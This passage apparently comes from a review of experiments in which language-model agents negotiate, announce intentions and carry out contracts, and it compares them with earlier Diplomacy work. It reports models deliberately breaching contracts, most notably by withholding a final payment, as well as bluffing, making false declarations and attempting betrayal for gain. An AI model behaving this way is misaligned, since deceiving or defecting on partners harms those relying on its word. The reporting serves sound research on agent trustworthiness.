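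Llama did badly when its partners used a different model. It tended to order cheap when the others said they would, but they then ordered expensive. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 while they averaged 2.37, and among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made its results worse. The gap lasted all ten rounds, although the agents could see who had broken their word. Llama resembled a Baseline Negotiator, which keeps trusting a partner after a breach.

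Repetition had mixed effects. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly every announcement in the first round and at most about one in ten by the end. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% by the fifth.

### Contracts with a final payment

A contract binds both sides, unlike an announcement, which doesn't oblige the listener to do anything. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests contracts between a customer and a supplier, such as a caterer. The two take turns over eleven weeks, with the customer making six payments and the supplier making five deliveries. To test keeping a contract separately from negotiating one, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and had language models carry them out against programmed partners.

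These partners closely resemble the Diplomacy agents:

| Programmed partner | What it does | Nearest Diplomacy agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational Complier** | Earns as much as it can within the contract | Baseline Negotiator |
| **Rational Exploiter** | Does whatever earns most against a complier | Conditional Deviator |
| **Rational Conditional Complier** | Complies until its partner breaches, then plays the best reply to an exploiter | Binary Negotiator |

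The exploiter plans for the whole contract, while a Conditional Deviator looks only one turn ahead. In practice, the exploiter never pays or delivers anything. The best response to such a partner is to stop trading too, so the conditional complier, unlike a Sanctioning Agent, loses nothing by retaliating. Stopping also does more damage here than shunning does in Diplomacy, because there is nobody else to trade with.

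The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, and told them to maximise their utility. Against conditional compliers, which broke a contract first only when bad luck forced them to, the models' breach rates ranged from 16% of games for Gemini as a supplier to 90% for GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer.

GPT-5.6-Sol typically received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. This is the safest breach available, because the contract ends with a payment and the supplier has no later delivery to hold back. Backward induction predicts this kind of last-round defection. It also resembles the Learned Deviator's strategy of waiting until retaliation hardly matters, although nobody programmed GPT-5.6-Sol to look for such a moment.

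As with the Learned Deviator, an average compliance rate can hide this kind of breach. A customer who makes five payments out of six has complied 83% of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol complied in 83.1% of its turns but broke the contract in nine games out of ten.

The gains from breaching were modest. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol earned 366 on average, about 6% more than the 344 that a conditional complier earned in its place. As suppliers, Claude and GPT-5.6-Sol earned 54 and 55, compared with 49 for the conditional complier. Gemini earned only 41, so breaching did not guarantee a higher profit.

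Ingredients could spoil or arrive short, so a supplier sometimes could not deliver what it owed. But the models breached about as often when an agent had a 95% chance of being able to comply as when it had a 55% chance, so the difficulty of complying does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. One Claude supplier delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped because it would lose less money by breaching.

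Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the researchers added to the prompt an instruction not to breach first, a description of incentives to comply, such as further dealings with the same partner, or both. Utility fell as well. With both additions, customers earned little more than a conditional complier, and suppliers earned substantially less, apparently because their breaches had been making up for weaker planning.

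Adding a single instruction can therefore achieve much of what Kramár and colleagues did by restricting an agent to permitted moves. It is less reliable, because some breaches remained, and it works only if whoever writes the prompt includes it. A company that profits from its agent's breaches has a reason to leave it out.

### When a broken promise is not a betrayal

An agent that makes promises in ordinary language may break one by mistake. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of language models exchanged messages and then each bought resources from a shared supply. If together they bought too much, neither earned anything. Each model could find the best plan on its own, but pairs often failed to reach it, partly because they lost track of what they had agreed. Even when their goals were fully compatible, they bought too much in 6.9% of rounds. Greed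 is an unlikely explanation, because neither model could gain from doing so.

Exchanging messages still helped the agents, even though the messages were non-binding and the agents sometimes failed to act on them. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could exchange messages achieved 63.2% of the best joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not.

An agent can also be right not to do what it promised if the person it promised no longer wants it done. This question never arises with Diplomacy contracts, because they expire after one turn. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how models handle such releases in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reason at length before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models took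 up a promise again when a bystander asked. Counting unkept promises would make the smaller models look more trustworthy, although they too failed to distinguish who could decide whether a promise still held.

Threats complicate the count further. An agent that threatens an attack and does not carry it out has made a false announcement, but its neighbour may be better off as a result. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for resources and declare their next attacks in advance. The agents made false declarations even without being told they could lie. Explicit permission led to more deception, mainly bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing.

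### How the designs compare with DeepMind's

The experiments with language models differ from the 2022 work in where the deal-breaking comes from, who can respond to it and what counts as a breach:

| Experiment | Source of the deal-breaking | Who can respond | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | A rule the researchers wrote | The victim, by shunning or attacking the offender | A move outside a contract the player accepted |
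| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | The model's training and its instructions | Nobody | An action that differs from an assigned announcement |
| *When Agents Lie* | The model's training and its instructions | The rest of the group, in later rounds | An action that differs from the agent's own announcement |
| *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* | The model's training and its instructions | The partner, by ending trade | Failing to pay or deliver under a contract the researchers wrote |

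The language models break commitments without a programmed rule for doing so, which no agent in the Diplomacy experiments did. But none of these three studies trained a model on its games, so they do not show an agent learning to break agreements because doing so raised its payoff. The models already had this behaviour before the games, and may have picked it up from human writing about strategy, from training that rewarded success at tasks, or from taking the instruction to maximise payoff literally. The sharp effect of changing the prompt suggests that the instruction matters a good deal.

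The studies also provide little evidence about the main defence that worked in 2022. An agent in the Diner's Dilemma can retaliate only by ordering an expensive dish, which raises the bill for honest and dishonest diners alike. A supplier can threaten to stop delivering, but this threat no longer works by the last payment. No agent could accept a loss to punish a specific offender, so the experiments did not test whether a majority of Sanctioning Agents would deter a language model.

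The models' breaches were often less selective than those of the Learned Deviator, which the researchers tuned against opponents that punished every breach. The games in both studies by Shi and colleagues had the same payoffs in every round or lasted only one round, so an agent had no better moment to wait for before breaking an agreement. The catering contracts did have such a moment, and GPT-5.6-Sol usually broke its agreement then.

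### Results on newer models

The models in these experiments range from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) retested GPT-5.6 Sol along with the more recent Qwen3.8 Max Prime, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Their system takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and finds or invents games in which that behaviour would be useful. It can also change the rules, the opponents or the instructions to make the behaviour more tempting. In one type of game, a trusting partner cooperates for several rounds on the basis of an explicit commitment, so the model can build credibility and then defect.

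When told to "play to win the game", the five models attempted betrayal in 49.7% of episodes (95% interval 39.2% to 60.6%). At least one model attempted it in 31 of the 38 games designed for this purpose. Because the researchers chose games that tempted the models to betray, the figure does not estimate how often they would betray a partner in ordinary use. It does show that some newer models are still willing to break a commitment for gain. Gu and colleagues left out Claude because it refused to take part in some of the tests, so they offer no comparison with the Claude models in the earlier studies. They used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, only to judge the others' behaviour, and did not test whether it would keep promises.
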